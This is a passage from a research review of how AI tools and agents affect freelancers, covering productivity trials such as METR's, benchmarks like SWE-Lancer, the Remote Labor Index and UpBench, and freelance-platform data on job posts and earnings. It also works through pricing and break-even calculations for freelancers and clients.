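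The gain also depended on the task. AI added $1.58 a minute on analysis and writing. On tasks that required other software, such as building a project chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it, AI added $0.34 a minute, a gain that could be due to chance. Merali's participants had only a text chat and had to operate the other software themselves. AI agents now do that, so this result is probably out of date.

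### Slower with AI, but convinced they were faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR, a research organization that studies what AI systems can do. METR paid 16 programmers $150 an hour to work on open-source software, whose code is public. The programmers had worked on their projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, such as fixing a bug. A random draw decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Anthropic's Claude models of early 2025.

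Developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they were allowed to use AI, with a plausible range from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they still thought it had saved them 20%. Economics experts had predicted a saving of 39%, and machine learning experts 38%.

Screen recordings show that with AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they also had to write prompts, wait for answers and check them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output.

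The setting was hard for AI because the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict quality standards. The slowdown was larger on tasks that the developers knew well. Becker and colleagues note that their results are consistent with large savings on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. A freelancer building a booking page for a new client is doing that kind of work, while one who has maintained the same client's system for years is closer to METR's developers. Hourly pay may also have contributed to the slowdown, since the developers earned nothing extra by finishing early, and some said they used AI because it took less effort.

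### When developers refused to work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The developers had newer agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, and METR paid them $50 an hour. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. The plausible ranges run from a 38% cut to a 9% increase for the returning developers and from a 15% cut to a 9% increase for the new ones, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

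The larger problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. More of them turned down the study than before, because they would have had to do half their tasks by hand. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. Another completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden.

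When developers leave out the tasks on which AI saves the most time, the measured saving is too small. Suppose a developer has five tasks that take 2 hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. The true saving is 60%, from 30 hours to 12. If the developer submits only the five small tasks, the measured saving is zero. The lower pay probably also kept some people out of the trial. Some participants ran an agent on one task while they worked on another, and then found it hard to say how long either had taken.

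METR repeated its study, although The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* reported that it could not. Becker and colleagues consider the new estimates unreliable and probably too low. They think AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but say their data are very weak evidence of the size of the increase. The first trial may have had a milder form of the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes withholding tasks that seemed too important or too daunting to do without AI. The 19% slowdown was a fair measurement of early-2025 tools on the tasks developers were willing to submit, but it is no longer a good guide to how agents affect developers' speed.

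### Freelancers in experiments, from code completion to agents

In the best-known experiment on AI and programming, reported in 2023, Sida Peng and colleagues asked freelance programmers hired through Upwork to write a basic web server, a program that answers requests from browsers. Some of them had GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested the next lines of code as they typed. According to *Academic Research on AI-Assisted Programming Productivity*, a summary of eight studies, those with Copilot finished 55.8% faster, with a plausible range from 21% to 89%, but only 35 of the 95 recruits completed the task. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, found no productivity figure repeated more often. Becker and colleagues object that the task was not typical of software work and that the AI's training data probably included many similar servers.

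Larger trials in companies found smaller time savings. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, by Cui, Demirer and colleagues, combined experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Developers with a code-completion tool finished 26% more tasks. If they worked the same hours, they spent about 21% less time per task, compared with 56% less in Peng's experiment. The 26% estimate is rough, since the data are consistent with increases from 6% to 46%.

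Both results predate AI agents. Of the later experiments, a Microsoft trial is the closest to freelance work. Bono, Cheng and Lozano (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent*, hired 162 freelancers on Upwork who had experience in managing who can log in to a company's systems. Each was paid $15 for showing up and another $35 to $85 depending on their combined ranking for speed and accuracy. Half of them could see suggestions from an agent Microsoft had built for this work. That half took 40 minutes to do the four tasks, compared with 62 minutes for the others, and scored 48% higher on accuracy. Bono and colleagues estimate that the agent saved 43% of the time at equal accuracy.

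Both groups could use other AI tools, so the result measures the time a specialized agent saved beyond any time saved by general assistants. But Microsoft was testing its own product in a simulated company, on the kind of tasks the agent was designed to do. General-purpose agents could save less time on messier jobs.

The time an agent saves on a first version may not carry over to later changes. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, had 54 computer science students build a web version of a game similar to tic-tac-toe for course credit. Some used an agent that edited their code, while others wrote most of the code themselves with a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. The agent group finished sooner and met more of the requirements, but scored much lower on questions about their own code. When everyone then had to add features with only the chatbot,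 the agent group did little better than the others. A freelancer would normally use the agent for the second job too, so these results matter mostly when the agent fails or a client wants the code explained.

The newest trial, Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), gave 400 social scientists free access to Claude Code, which Anthropic makes, for months rather than for a single task. After six months, they had started 14% more projects than a control group but had not submitted or posted more papers. Six months is a short time to produce a paper, and many people in the control group used AI anyway. For data analysis, 35% of the control group used AI, compared with 42% of those with free access.

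In the same survey, social scientists who had taken up agents on their own before the trial produced more research than those who had not. Some of that difference probably comes from the kind of person who adopts a new tool early, which is why random assignment matters. Comparisons of freelancers who do and don't use AI have the same problem.

### Quoting a price from a felt saving

A freelancer who quotes a fixed price has to predict how long the job will take with AI. Suppose the programmer from the booking page example needs 10 hours by hand, charges $60 an hour, and believes, as the developers in METR's study did, that AI saves 20% of the time. The programmer then quotes $480 for 8 hours of work. If AI instead makes the job take 19% longer, it takes 11.9 hours and the programmer earns about $40 an hour.

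People can also underestimate how much AI helps them. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) notes that Peng's participants estimated their gain at about 35%, when the measured figure was 56%. A programmer who made the same mistake on a 10-hour job at $60 an hour would quote 6.5 hours, or $390, and finish in 4.4 hours, for an effective rate of about $88. The programmer benefits if the client accepts, but a rival who knows the true time can bid $300 and still earn $68 an hour.

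The errors run in opposite directions, so a freelancer can't correct for them by subtracting a fixed percentage. Becker and colleagues measured the overestimate in early 2025, and nobody has shown that it is the same with current agents. Published research helps only partly, because many studies also rely on participants' impressions. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review of studies of AI coding assistants, found that half of their time measures were based on how participants felt rather than on a clock. A freelancer's own log is better evidence if it includes similar jobs done without AI.

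### Checking time and tool costs

The log also has to include time spent briefing the AI, checking its output and correcting it. The freelancer subtracts the cost of the tools from the price before working out an effective hourly rate. Suppose writing code takes 6 of the 10 hours on the booking page, and talking to the client, testing and putting the page online take the other 4. If an agent writes all the code but needs 2 hours of briefing and checking, the job still takes 6 hours, a saving of only 40%.

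In *Generation of Web Apps with Agentic IDEs* (2026), three agents built small web applications in 6.5 to 14 minutes on average, but developers had to check the code and return it to the agents a few times with detailed instructions.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found the same thing on a larger scale in records from real projects. They matched more than 100,000 programmers who adopted AI tools with similar programmers from a year earlier. After programmers had adopted every kind of tool, including agents that work on their own, their commits (saved sets of code changes) rose by 180%, but releases of finished software by only 30%. If they worked the same hours as before, each commit took 64% less time and each release 23% less. For a client buying a finished page, the release figure is the closer comparison.

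*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found, in data from 718 companies, that reviewing code took longer and more changes needed revision after companies adopted agents. This is one reason releases rose so much less than commits. Neither study assigned the tools at random, so some of the increase in commits and releases may reflect who adopted them, but that would not easily explain the gap between the two.

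The cost of AI tools varies widely. *Building AI-Intensive Software with AI* (Neves, Gama and Garcia, 2026) tracked six Brazilian students who built a complete application with AI over one term. They spent $69 on tools and logged 35 hours, or about $2 an hour. *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* (Bennett and colleagues, 2026) allowed each participant up to $100 of AI use per 3.5 hours of programming, or about $29 an hour for someone who used it all.

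If a tool costs c dollars per hour of use and an hour of the freelancer's time is worth w dollars, the tool pays for itself only if it cuts the hours worked by more than a fraction c / (w + c).

| Tool cost per hour worked | Freelancer's time worth $20 an hour | Freelancer's time worth $60 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | 9% | 3% |
| $29 | 59% | 33% |

The heaviest agent use can be worth the cost for a well-paid programmer but lose money for a low-paid one, even if both save the same number of hours. With a flat monthly subscription, the cost per job depends on how many jobs the freelancer has that month. With metered billing, the agent's failed attempts cost money too.

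Neves and colleagues first calculated that the project would have cost 19.4 times as much without AI. But they had priced the AI by the amount of text it processed, although the coding agent ran on a flat subscription, and had valued the work at wages about 85% above local ones. A freelancer could easily make the same errors. Correcting both reduced the ratio to 9.9, which still depends on an untested estimate that professionals would have needed 329 hours without AI.

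### Whether novices or experts gain most

In most experiments with early AI tools, less experienced people gained the most. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) lists several of these experiments. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that an AI assistant raised the productivity of customer support staff by 14–15% on average and by 34% for novices. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang found large time savings in professional writing, mostly among less skilled workers. Cui and colleagues found that less experienced programmers gained more and were also more likely to use the tool. Because separate teams found this pattern in different occupations, the evidence for it is fairly strong for chat assistants and code completion on short, well-defined tasks.

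There is less evidence on agents. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, students who knew more about web programming did better than novices on the first task when using the chatbot, but with the agent, novices did as well as experts. Nearly everyone in the agent group scored high, so the task may have been too easy to show a difference. The more knowledgeable students still understood their code better.

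Bono and colleagues found that experience affected the results on only one of four tasks, but 129 of their 162 freelancers had more than three years of experience, so there were few novices to compare. Demirer and colleagues saw larger increases among less active programmers, some of whom may be experts who write little public code. METR's first trial, in which AI slowed people down, included only experts. Their advantage came partly from knowing one project well, which a freelancer who moves between clients doesn't.

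These comparisons also define novices differently, for example by months in a job, a quiz score or how much code someone publishes. If novices do gain more, they compete more closely with experts, whose prices may then fall, as in the commoditization argument.

In August 2026, Bennett and colleagues randomly assigned 6,806 employees of an Indian IT company to work with no AI, a weaker model or a choice of models that included stronger ones. They expected about 5,000 to attend. They predicted that AI would help people more if they had more coding knowledge and experience, which is the opposite of what most earlier experiments found. Each person worked from both a formal specification and the transcript of an interview in which a non-technical person explains what they need. They expected AI to help less with the interviews, which resemble the instructions many freelancers get from clients.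 They have not yet published results.

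## Tests of AI systems on real freelance projects

The experiments above timed people who used AI, but a client thinking of using an AI agent instead of hiring someone needs to know how often the agent can finish the whole job alone. Since 2025, several research teams have measured this by giving agents jobs that freelancers had already done, mostly for paying clients, and then checking the results.

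### Software jobs with a price attached

Samuel Miserendino and colleagues at OpenAI published SWE-Lancer, one of the earliest such tests, in 2025. It contains more than 1,400 software tasks from Upwork that together paid over $1 million, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review of tests of AI agents. In some tasks the model writes code, for anything from a small bug fix to a new feature worth $32,000, and automated tests check whether the code works. In the others it reads competing technical proposals for a job and tries to pick the one the real manager chose.

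SWE-Lancer credits a model with the full price of each task it gets right and nothing for the rest. If three tasks pay $250, $1,000 and $8,000, a model that solves only the first two passes 67% of the tasks but earns $1,250 of the $9,250 available, or 14%. Since clients usually pay more for harder work, a model can't earn much by fixing only small bugs.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, passed 26.2% of the coding tasks and 44.9% of the manager tasks. The tasks it passed were worth about $403,000. That total overstates the freelance pay the model could have replaced, because part of it came from choosing between proposals, which is the client's job.

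### How the Remote Labor Index works

Freelancers also sell animations, floor plans and logos, which tests of software jobs don't include. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tried to cover more of the market in *Remote Labor Index*. Most of them worked at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, or Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers. They posted jobs on Upwork in 43 categories and bought samples of past work from 358 freelancers, at an average of $41 a project. The freelancers had each done 89 earlier jobs on average. They supplied 550 projects, of which 207 remained after several rounds of checking and cleaning. The researchers brought the total to 240 by commissioning work and by asking the makers of work they had found online to provide it.

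Each project consists of a brief, the files needed to do the work and the professional's finished result. One asks for a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, another for a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company. The professionals also reported what they had earned and how long the work had taken. The averages were $632.60 and 28.9 hours, or about $22 an hour. The medians were lower, at $200 and 11.5 hours, because a few large projects (the most expensive cost $22,500) raise the averages. Some prices are instead the professional's estimate of a fair fee, and none are adjusted for inflation, so the same work would probably cost somewhat more now.

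An agent receives the brief and the files, and the researchers instruct it not to ask questions. Three judges then independently compare its work with the professional's. Each decides whether a reasonable client would reject the agent's work, accept it as equally good or find it better, and the majority decides. If the professional left out something minor, the judges do not hold the same omission against the agent. Mazeika and colleagues had first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards.

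The automation rate is the share of projects on which the judges rate the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. A $50 project and a $20,000 project count the same, and a nearly finished result counts as a failure.

The judges agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that their judgments were reliable because almost every project failed in the first round. Two judges who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree 95% of the time. The follow-up checks are more reassuring, since the researchers reviewed every result that the judges had passed, and two researchers re-examined 50 random comparisons and found no good work that the judges had failed.

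### From 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months

When the test launched in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, matched the professional on 6 of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. It would have earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, so the projects it succeeded on paid less than average. Across all the agents, the judges found poor quality in 46% of the results and missing parts in 36%. Some agents delivered an 8-second video when the brief asked for 8 minutes.

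| Date | Best agent so far | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | about 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | about 99 |

The first three rows come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The last comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which also reports scores of about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The 41.3% appears to be the highest score published by early December 2026.

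Scale Labs' public ranking, the *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, gives no margin of error. If the 240 projects were a random sample of similar work, the true rate for Fable 5.2 could be anywhere from about 35% to 48% because of sampling error alone. The rise since 2025 is far larger than that range.

Better models account for only part of the higher score, because the testers also gave the agents more resources. In 2025, the testers capped each run at $30, and the average run cost $2.34. By July 2026, an agent could work for up to 24 hours on a computer with more than 30 professional programs. The budget was $50 a project, or $150 for Fable 5, and a second agent criticized the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. Clients can buy the extra computing time as well as the better model, so they can get the improved results too, but they would pay more for them.

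The Center for AI Safety also found that agents' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly with the hours a professional had needed for a project. Agents took minutes to finish some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours, but failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly. So a client can learn little from the size of a job about whether an agent can do it.

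### Upwork's tests with expert feedback

Upwork has run its own tests, in which an expert can send the AI's work back. *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used 322 jobs that Upwork clients had paid for, in eight fields from accounting to translation. The researchers chose simple, clearly described jobs with a fixed price and a single milestone. Highly rated freelancers wrote a checklist of 5 to 20 items for each job and rated each item's importance. An agent's work counted as complete only if it met every item marked critical or important.

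When an agent failed, it usually got a second attempt with the expert's comments on each item.

| Model behind the agent | Passed at first attempt | Passed after one round of feedback | Share of retried jobs that then passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% | 18% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% | 19% |

Success varied a lot by field. Claude passed 68% of the web and software jobs at the first attempt and 84% after feedback. Feedback raised its pass rate from 51% to 61% in writing, from 21% to 27% in administrative support, and from 17% to 33% in translation. There were only 12 translation jobs, so one more success would have added 8 points.

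Feedback probably helped, but the test can't show how much because Yi and colleagues never gave the agents a second attempt without comments. They acknowledge that an agent that tries again may succeed by luck. They also did not check whether two experts would grade the same work alike. Upwork earns money when clients hire people, so it has an interest in finding that experts add value.

The Remote Labor Index also tested two of these models in 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed about 20% of Upwork's jobs but 0.8% of the index's projects, and GPT-5 passed 20% of the jobs and 1.7% of the projects. The models ran with different software in the two tests, but the gap surely comes mainly from the choice of jobs and the standard for passing them. A success rate on one set of jobs is therefore a poor guide to the rate on another, and a client with simple, well-described work can expect a higher success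 rate than the index's.

### What a success rate is worth to a client

Suppose a freelancer would charge $600 for a job, and the client can try an agent first for $20. The client has to brief the agent and check the result. If the result is no good, the client pays the freelancer $600 after all. With a success rate p, the average cost is

$20 + the cost of the client's time + (1 − p) × $600.

As in the booking page example, the client's time is worth $80 an hour. The table uses the best scores from October 2025, July 2026 and November 2026.

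| Client's time on briefing and checking | 2.5% success | 15.8% success | 41.3% success | Success rate needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes ($20) | $625 | $545 | $392 | 6.7% |
| 1 hour ($80) | $685 | $605 | $452 | 16.7% |
| 3 hours ($240) | $845 | $765 | $612 | 43.3% |

At a 2.5% success rate, trying the agent first loses money even if checking is quick. At 41.3%, it saves the client an average of $148 if checking takes an hour but loses an average of $12 if it takes three. The client's time now matters more than the price of the run, since even a $50 run would cost only $30 more.

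The judges of the index took 11.4 minutes on average, but they had training and could look at the professional's version, and many of the agents' errors were glaring. Mazeika and colleagues expect checking to take longer as the work improves. A July 2026 project that called for a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic pictures of it shows why. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. A client who looked only at the picture would have accepted the work.

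Clients can't yet rely on another AI to check the work either. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on earlier models. It then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges had passed 6.25%, so the humans had rejected roughly two-thirds or more of the projects it accepted. It did rank the models in nearly the right order, which makes it more useful to researchers comparing models than to a client checking a single project.

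The calculation also gives the highest fee at which a client would still go straight to a freelancer. With an hour of checking, trying the agent costs $100 and saves the freelancer's fee 41.3% of the time, so it is worthwhile only if the fee is above $100 ÷ 0.413, or $242. At a success rate of 15.8%, the limit was $633. On the index's median project, at $200, trying Fable 5.2 first would cost $217 on average, so hiring a freelancer directly is cheaper. These figures assume that a cheap job takes as long to check as an expensive one, but small jobs are usually quicker to check.

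Yi and colleagues give nearly the opposite advice, which is to use agents for low-value work and people for high-value work. They value each option at s × V − c, where s is the success rate, V is what the finished job is worth to the client and c is the cost. A more reliable but more expensive option becomes better when V exceeds the difference in cost divided by the difference in success rate. For a $600 freelancer who always succeeds and a $20 agent that succeeds 41.3% of the time, this threshold is $580 ÷ 0.587, or about $988. The agent is the better choice if the job is worth less than that to the client.

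In Yi and colleagues' formula, a client whose agent fails gives up and loses the value of the job, whereas in the table the client then hires a freelancer. The formula fits work that the client could do without. A firm would not pay a freelancer $600 for a page worth $300 to it, but a $20 agent run is worth about $104 on average, before any checking. Agents that succeed on such jobs take no work from freelancers, because the firm would not have hired one. The table fits work that the client needs done anyway, which is where freelancers could lose jobs.

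A second attempt is less attractive than the first. If writing comments and checking again takes the client another hour, valued at $80, and the run costs $20, the retry costs $100. Upwork's agents completed between 18% and 23% of the failed jobs on a retry, which on a $600 job saves an average of $108 to $140, so the client gains at most $40 on average. These rates come from simple jobs and 2025 models, and newer agents may do better. But a client who already has a freelancer in mind may save money by paying that freelancer to repair the agent's draft, which can cost less than starting again.

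Mazeika and colleagues report their own measure of savings, called autoflation. They add up the cost of the cheapest successful result for each project, whether from a person or an agent. This leaves out failed runs and the time spent checking, so it is the saving for someone who knows in advance which jobs the agent can do.

### What the tests leave out

The briefs in these tests are clearer than most. For the index, the professional who had done the work supplied the brief, and the researchers made sure it was complete. Yi and colleagues dropped any job post that would have needed substantial follow-up questions. A real client often doesn't know what they want until a freelancer asks. If a firm's post asks only for "a booking page", someone has to find out whether customers pay in advance. An agent that guesses wrong can produce a working page that the firm can't use.

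The projects also stay the same from start to finish, whereas real clients change their minds. The feedback in Upwork's tests corrects the work against a fixed checklist. Yi and colleagues excluded hourly contracts because the scope was too unclear to grade, and Mazeika and colleagues left out open-ended roles. The results therefore apply much more to fixed-price work than to hourly work.

The agents also don't have to work inside a client's systems. Mazeika and colleagues excluded jobs that involve a client's live services, and Yi and colleagues checked for posts that required outside accounts, such as an admin account for an online shop. A freelancer who adds a booking page to a firm's website usually needs the site's password. Giving an agent the same access takes time, and a mistake can bring down a working site.

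No test measures the harm an agent's errors could do. An empty file and a financial report with one wrong total both count as failures, though the client will notice the empty file at once and may act on the wrong total. A freelancer who delivers bad work on Upwork risks losing the payment in escrow and getting a poor rating. A client who uses an agent usually pays for the run even if it fails and bears any damage alone.

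For these reasons, in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect scores on the index and two similar tests to rise as AI becomes more useful, but argue that even high scores would not mean that AI could do a whole job. Their employer, the research organization Epoch AI, has since tested agents on its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, where the agent has to find the background information itself. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best models scored 65% on average. A month later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Fable 5.2, which matches professionals on 41.3% of the index, was one of the six. Epoch is one small employer judging AI on its own tasks, and salaried work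 probably depends more on background knowledge than a one-off freelance job does.

Other omissions make AI look weaker than it is. Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of those projects, and few of the remaining projects are plain text. The index leans toward video, 3D modeling, graphic design and games. A score of 41.3% therefore doesn't mean that agents can do 41.3% of freelance work, and for copywriters the share was probably higher even in 2025. The index also tests agents without human help. A client who can fix a nearly finished result in 20 minutes ends up with usable work, even though the judges would record that result as a failure.

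## Platform records: jobs and earnings since ChatGPT

Freelancers lose work only when clients stop hiring them, however well AI agents do on test projects. Several research teams have looked for such losses in freelance platform records, comparing fields more exposed to AI with less exposed ones before and after ChatGPT's release. They agree that writers and translators lost work, but their estimates of the loss range from 2% to 30%, and they disagree about whether programmers lost or gained work.

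### Clients posted about a fifth fewer jobs

Job posts show what clients wanted to buy, whether or not they hired anyone. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, found that within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding jobs had fallen 21% relative to posts for "manual-intensive" work. Posts for image creation fell 17% after image generators came out. The sample was 1.4 million posts on a large platform from July 2021 to July 2023, according to The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs*. According to The Hustle's *AI is coming for your online freelance jobs*, posts fell more for writers (30%) than for programmers (20%). The remaining posts in these fields drew more competition, were more complex and offered higher pay. Average pay can rise when the lowest-paid jobs disappear, even if no remaining job pays more than before.

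Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, had records of bids and payments as well as posts. They followed 1.6 million jobs on a large platform from September 2021 to August 2023 and grouped them by required skills into 1,082 small markets. They report that in the more exposed markets, posts fell by about 20% relative to the others, bids by 15% and total payments by 27% (log differences of 0.221, 0.168 and 0.315). Because posts fell more than bids, each remaining job drew about 15% more bids.

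In *Winners and losers of generative AI*, Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025) sorted more than 3 million job posts into 116 groups by the skills they asked for. They used a newer model to label each group by what a language model could do in late 2022, and checked the labels themselves. In 12 groups, mostly writing and translation, someone without expertise could use AI to match a freelancer's work. In 59 groups, including much of programming, AI could at least halve an expert's time but not replace the expert. They classed the other 45, such as graphic design, as unaffected.

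Posts in the 12 replaceable groups fell 24% relative to the unaffected ones, but that doesn't mean that a quarter of the jobs vanished. Posts in the unaffected groups rose by 17% after ChatGPT's release. A replaceable group with 100 posts a week before would therefore have had 117 if it had kept pace, and instead had about 89. Its posts fell by 11%, and the rest of the 24% is growth that it missed. (Teutloff and colleagues give 7%, but they get it by subtracting one percentage from the other.)

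The three results for posts are close (20%, 21% and 24%), but they are not fully independent. All cover nearly the same two years, and Teutloff and colleagues describe Liu's dataset as similar to their own. None of the teams names its platform, so some may have counted the same posts.

### Short and simple jobs fell most

Clients on the platform that Teutloff and colleagues studied estimate how long a job will take when they post it. In the replaceable groups, posts for jobs of up to three weeks fell by 25% relative to unaffected work. The estimated falls for longer jobs were smaller, from 13% for jobs of three to nine weeks to 6% for jobs of 18 weeks or more, and all of them could be due to chance. About half of all posts were for the shortest jobs, so these accounted for most of the lost posts.

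The decline also varied by type of text. Posts for writing "about us" pages fell by 59% and posts for real estate writing by 52%, while the largest group, blog writing, fell by 20%. Translation between Western European languages fell by 23%, but translation of less common languages such as Arabic and Hebrew held up better, probably because language models handled them less well. Fiction and video scripts showed no clear fall, as one would expect if clients give AI the work that is easiest to describe and check.

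Posts for building AI chatbots rose by 179%, and posts for machine learning also rose. But chatbot work started from a small base, so it could not make up for the lost writing jobs, and few writers could have taken it. Teutloff and colleagues warn against reading too much into any one of the 71 groups, since a few large changes will arise by chance. They also found that posts for web programming in JavaScript, HTML and CSS fell more than posts for other programming.

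### Contracts and earnings per freelancer

Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2023), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, studied freelancers' contracts instead of clients' posts. They used the work histories of about 92,500 Upwork freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023 to compare writers, proofreaders and copy editors with freelancers in other occupations. They report that after ChatGPT's release, the writers' monthly contracts fell by 2% and their earnings by 5.2%. They found similar losses among designers and image editors after the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney came out in 2022, but Liu and colleagues found no significant effect of image generators.

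Qiao and colleagues tested their inflection-point model of occupations, discussed earlier, on records from a large unnamed platform. They compared May to October 2022 with January to October 2023, leaving out the two months around ChatGPT's release. To find the effect on translators, they matched them with construction designers who had similar experience, prices and ratings but whose work ChatGPT could hardly do. Relative to the designers, translators took 9% fewer jobs and earned 29.7% less. Web developers took 6.4% more jobs and earned 66.5% more.

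Earnings changed much more than the number of jobs did, mostly because of how the researchers measured the change. A translator who loses 9% of their jobs would have to lose the best-paid ones, or cut prices sharply, to earn 30% less, but the measured gap can arise without either.

Most freelancers on these platforms get no job in most months. In Hui and colleagues' data, the average freelancer worked in 18% of months. Researchers like to use logarithms because small differences in them can be read as percentages, but zero has no logarithm, so they usually add 1 to every number first or use a similar function that accepts zeros. If 20 of 100 translators each get one $600 job in a month, and only 17 do after ChatGPT, jobs and earnings both fall by 15%.

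| How the change is measured | Jobs | Earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Actual totals | −15% | −15% |
| Logarithm after adding 1, earnings in dollars | −2% | −17% |
| Logarithm after adding 1, earnings in cents | −2% | −28% |

On this scale, going from one job to none counts as a small change in jobs and a huge change in earnings. The result even depends on whether the researcher counts earnings in dollars or cents. Qiao and colleagues include months without work, so they must have done something similar. Read literally, their estimates imply that marketing and branding freelancers' earnings rose by about 250% after ChatGPT's release, while filled marketing jobs rose by only 6%. The direction of their results may be right, but the percentages for earnings are not usable.

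The same problem makes Hui and colleagues' 2% too small. They also report that a writer's chance of getting any new job in a given month fell by 1.2 percentage points, which they put at about a tenth of the previous level, and that writers who did get work took 4.7% fewer jobs. Together, these changes imply that the total number of jobs fell by about 14%, or 11% if the starting level is taken to be 18%, the average for the whole sample. These figures are rough, but they are much closer to the fall in posts than to the 2% that people usually quote from this work.

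### Web developers and the comparison with construction designers

Studies disagree on whether programmers gained or lost. Demirci and colleagues found a large fall in coding posts, and Liu and colleagues found that programming posts fell about as much as posts in other exposed markets. Teutloff and colleagues found no clear change across the 59 groups in which AI helps experts. Only Qiao and colleagues found a gain.

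Their comparison group probably explains this. They compared freelancers in 13 fields, including translation and web development, with construction designers. Ten of the fields appeared to gain work, including financial planning, contract law and photography. Photographers did best, with about 24% more jobs than comparable construction designers. Yet photography's exposure score is only 0.02, and it seems unlikely that a chatbot brought photographers a quarter more work within a year. Construction designers more likely had a bad year. Interest rates were rising, which tends to slow building, and a slump among the designers would make every other field look better.

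One way to check is to compare the other fields with photography. Web developers' 6.4% gain then becomes a loss of about 14%, and translators' 9% loss becomes about 27%. The adjustment is crude because Qiao and colleagues matched each field with a different set of construction designers, and photographers may have had a good year for reasons specific to photography. But the adjusted losses are similar to the 20% for programmers and 30% for writers that The Hustle attributes to Demirci and colleagues.

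Qiao and colleagues found that the fields had moved in parallel before ChatGPT, but this check would miss any slump in construction that began in 2023. When they weighted the construction designers so that their past record more closely resembled that of the other group, the translators' loss shrank to about 5% and the developers' gain to about 4%.

They used the same data to test the model's prediction that freelancers in a field cannot go from losing work to gaining it as AI improves. OpenAI's release of the more capable GPT-4 in March 2023 gave them a second date to examine. Writers and translators lost jobs after both releases. In four fields (information security, financial planning, contract law and community management), freelancers gained jobs after ChatGPT and then lost them after GPT-4. As the model predicts, no field went from loss to gain. However, the losses in law and community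 management were too small to distinguish from zero, and the other two were only weakly significant. A continuing slump among construction designers would also hide losses elsewhere, so the results support the model only modestly.

### Losses among top freelancers and novices

Hui and colleagues found no sign that the best freelancers were safer from losing work. They split writers by six measures of quality, including past earnings, success rate, posted hourly rate and Upwork's "top rated" badge. The better half lost more jobs on every measure, but the difference was clearly larger than chance would produce on only two. The pattern was stronger among designers. Those with above-median past earnings lost 7% more jobs and 14% more income than the rest.

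The researchers' later summary, Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, states the finding without these hedges. Its explanation, similar to the commoditization argument, is that clients now see less reason to pay for a reputation. Qiao and colleagues found a similar pattern among translators, where those with more past jobs lost about 14% of their monthly jobs, compared with 4% for the less experienced, but experience made no difference among web developers.

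These results have the same weakness as the averages above. Suppose AI reduces every writer's work by a tenth. A busy writer goes from 2 jobs a month to 1.8, which the scale used by Hui and colleagues records as a fall of about 9%. A writer who gets one job in 10% of months now gets one in 9% of months, which the scale records as a fall of less than 1%. The busy writer seems to have lost ten times as much, although both lost the same share. Busy freelancers may have lost a larger share, but these estimates can't show whether they did. The estimates do make it unlikely that a good record protected anyone.

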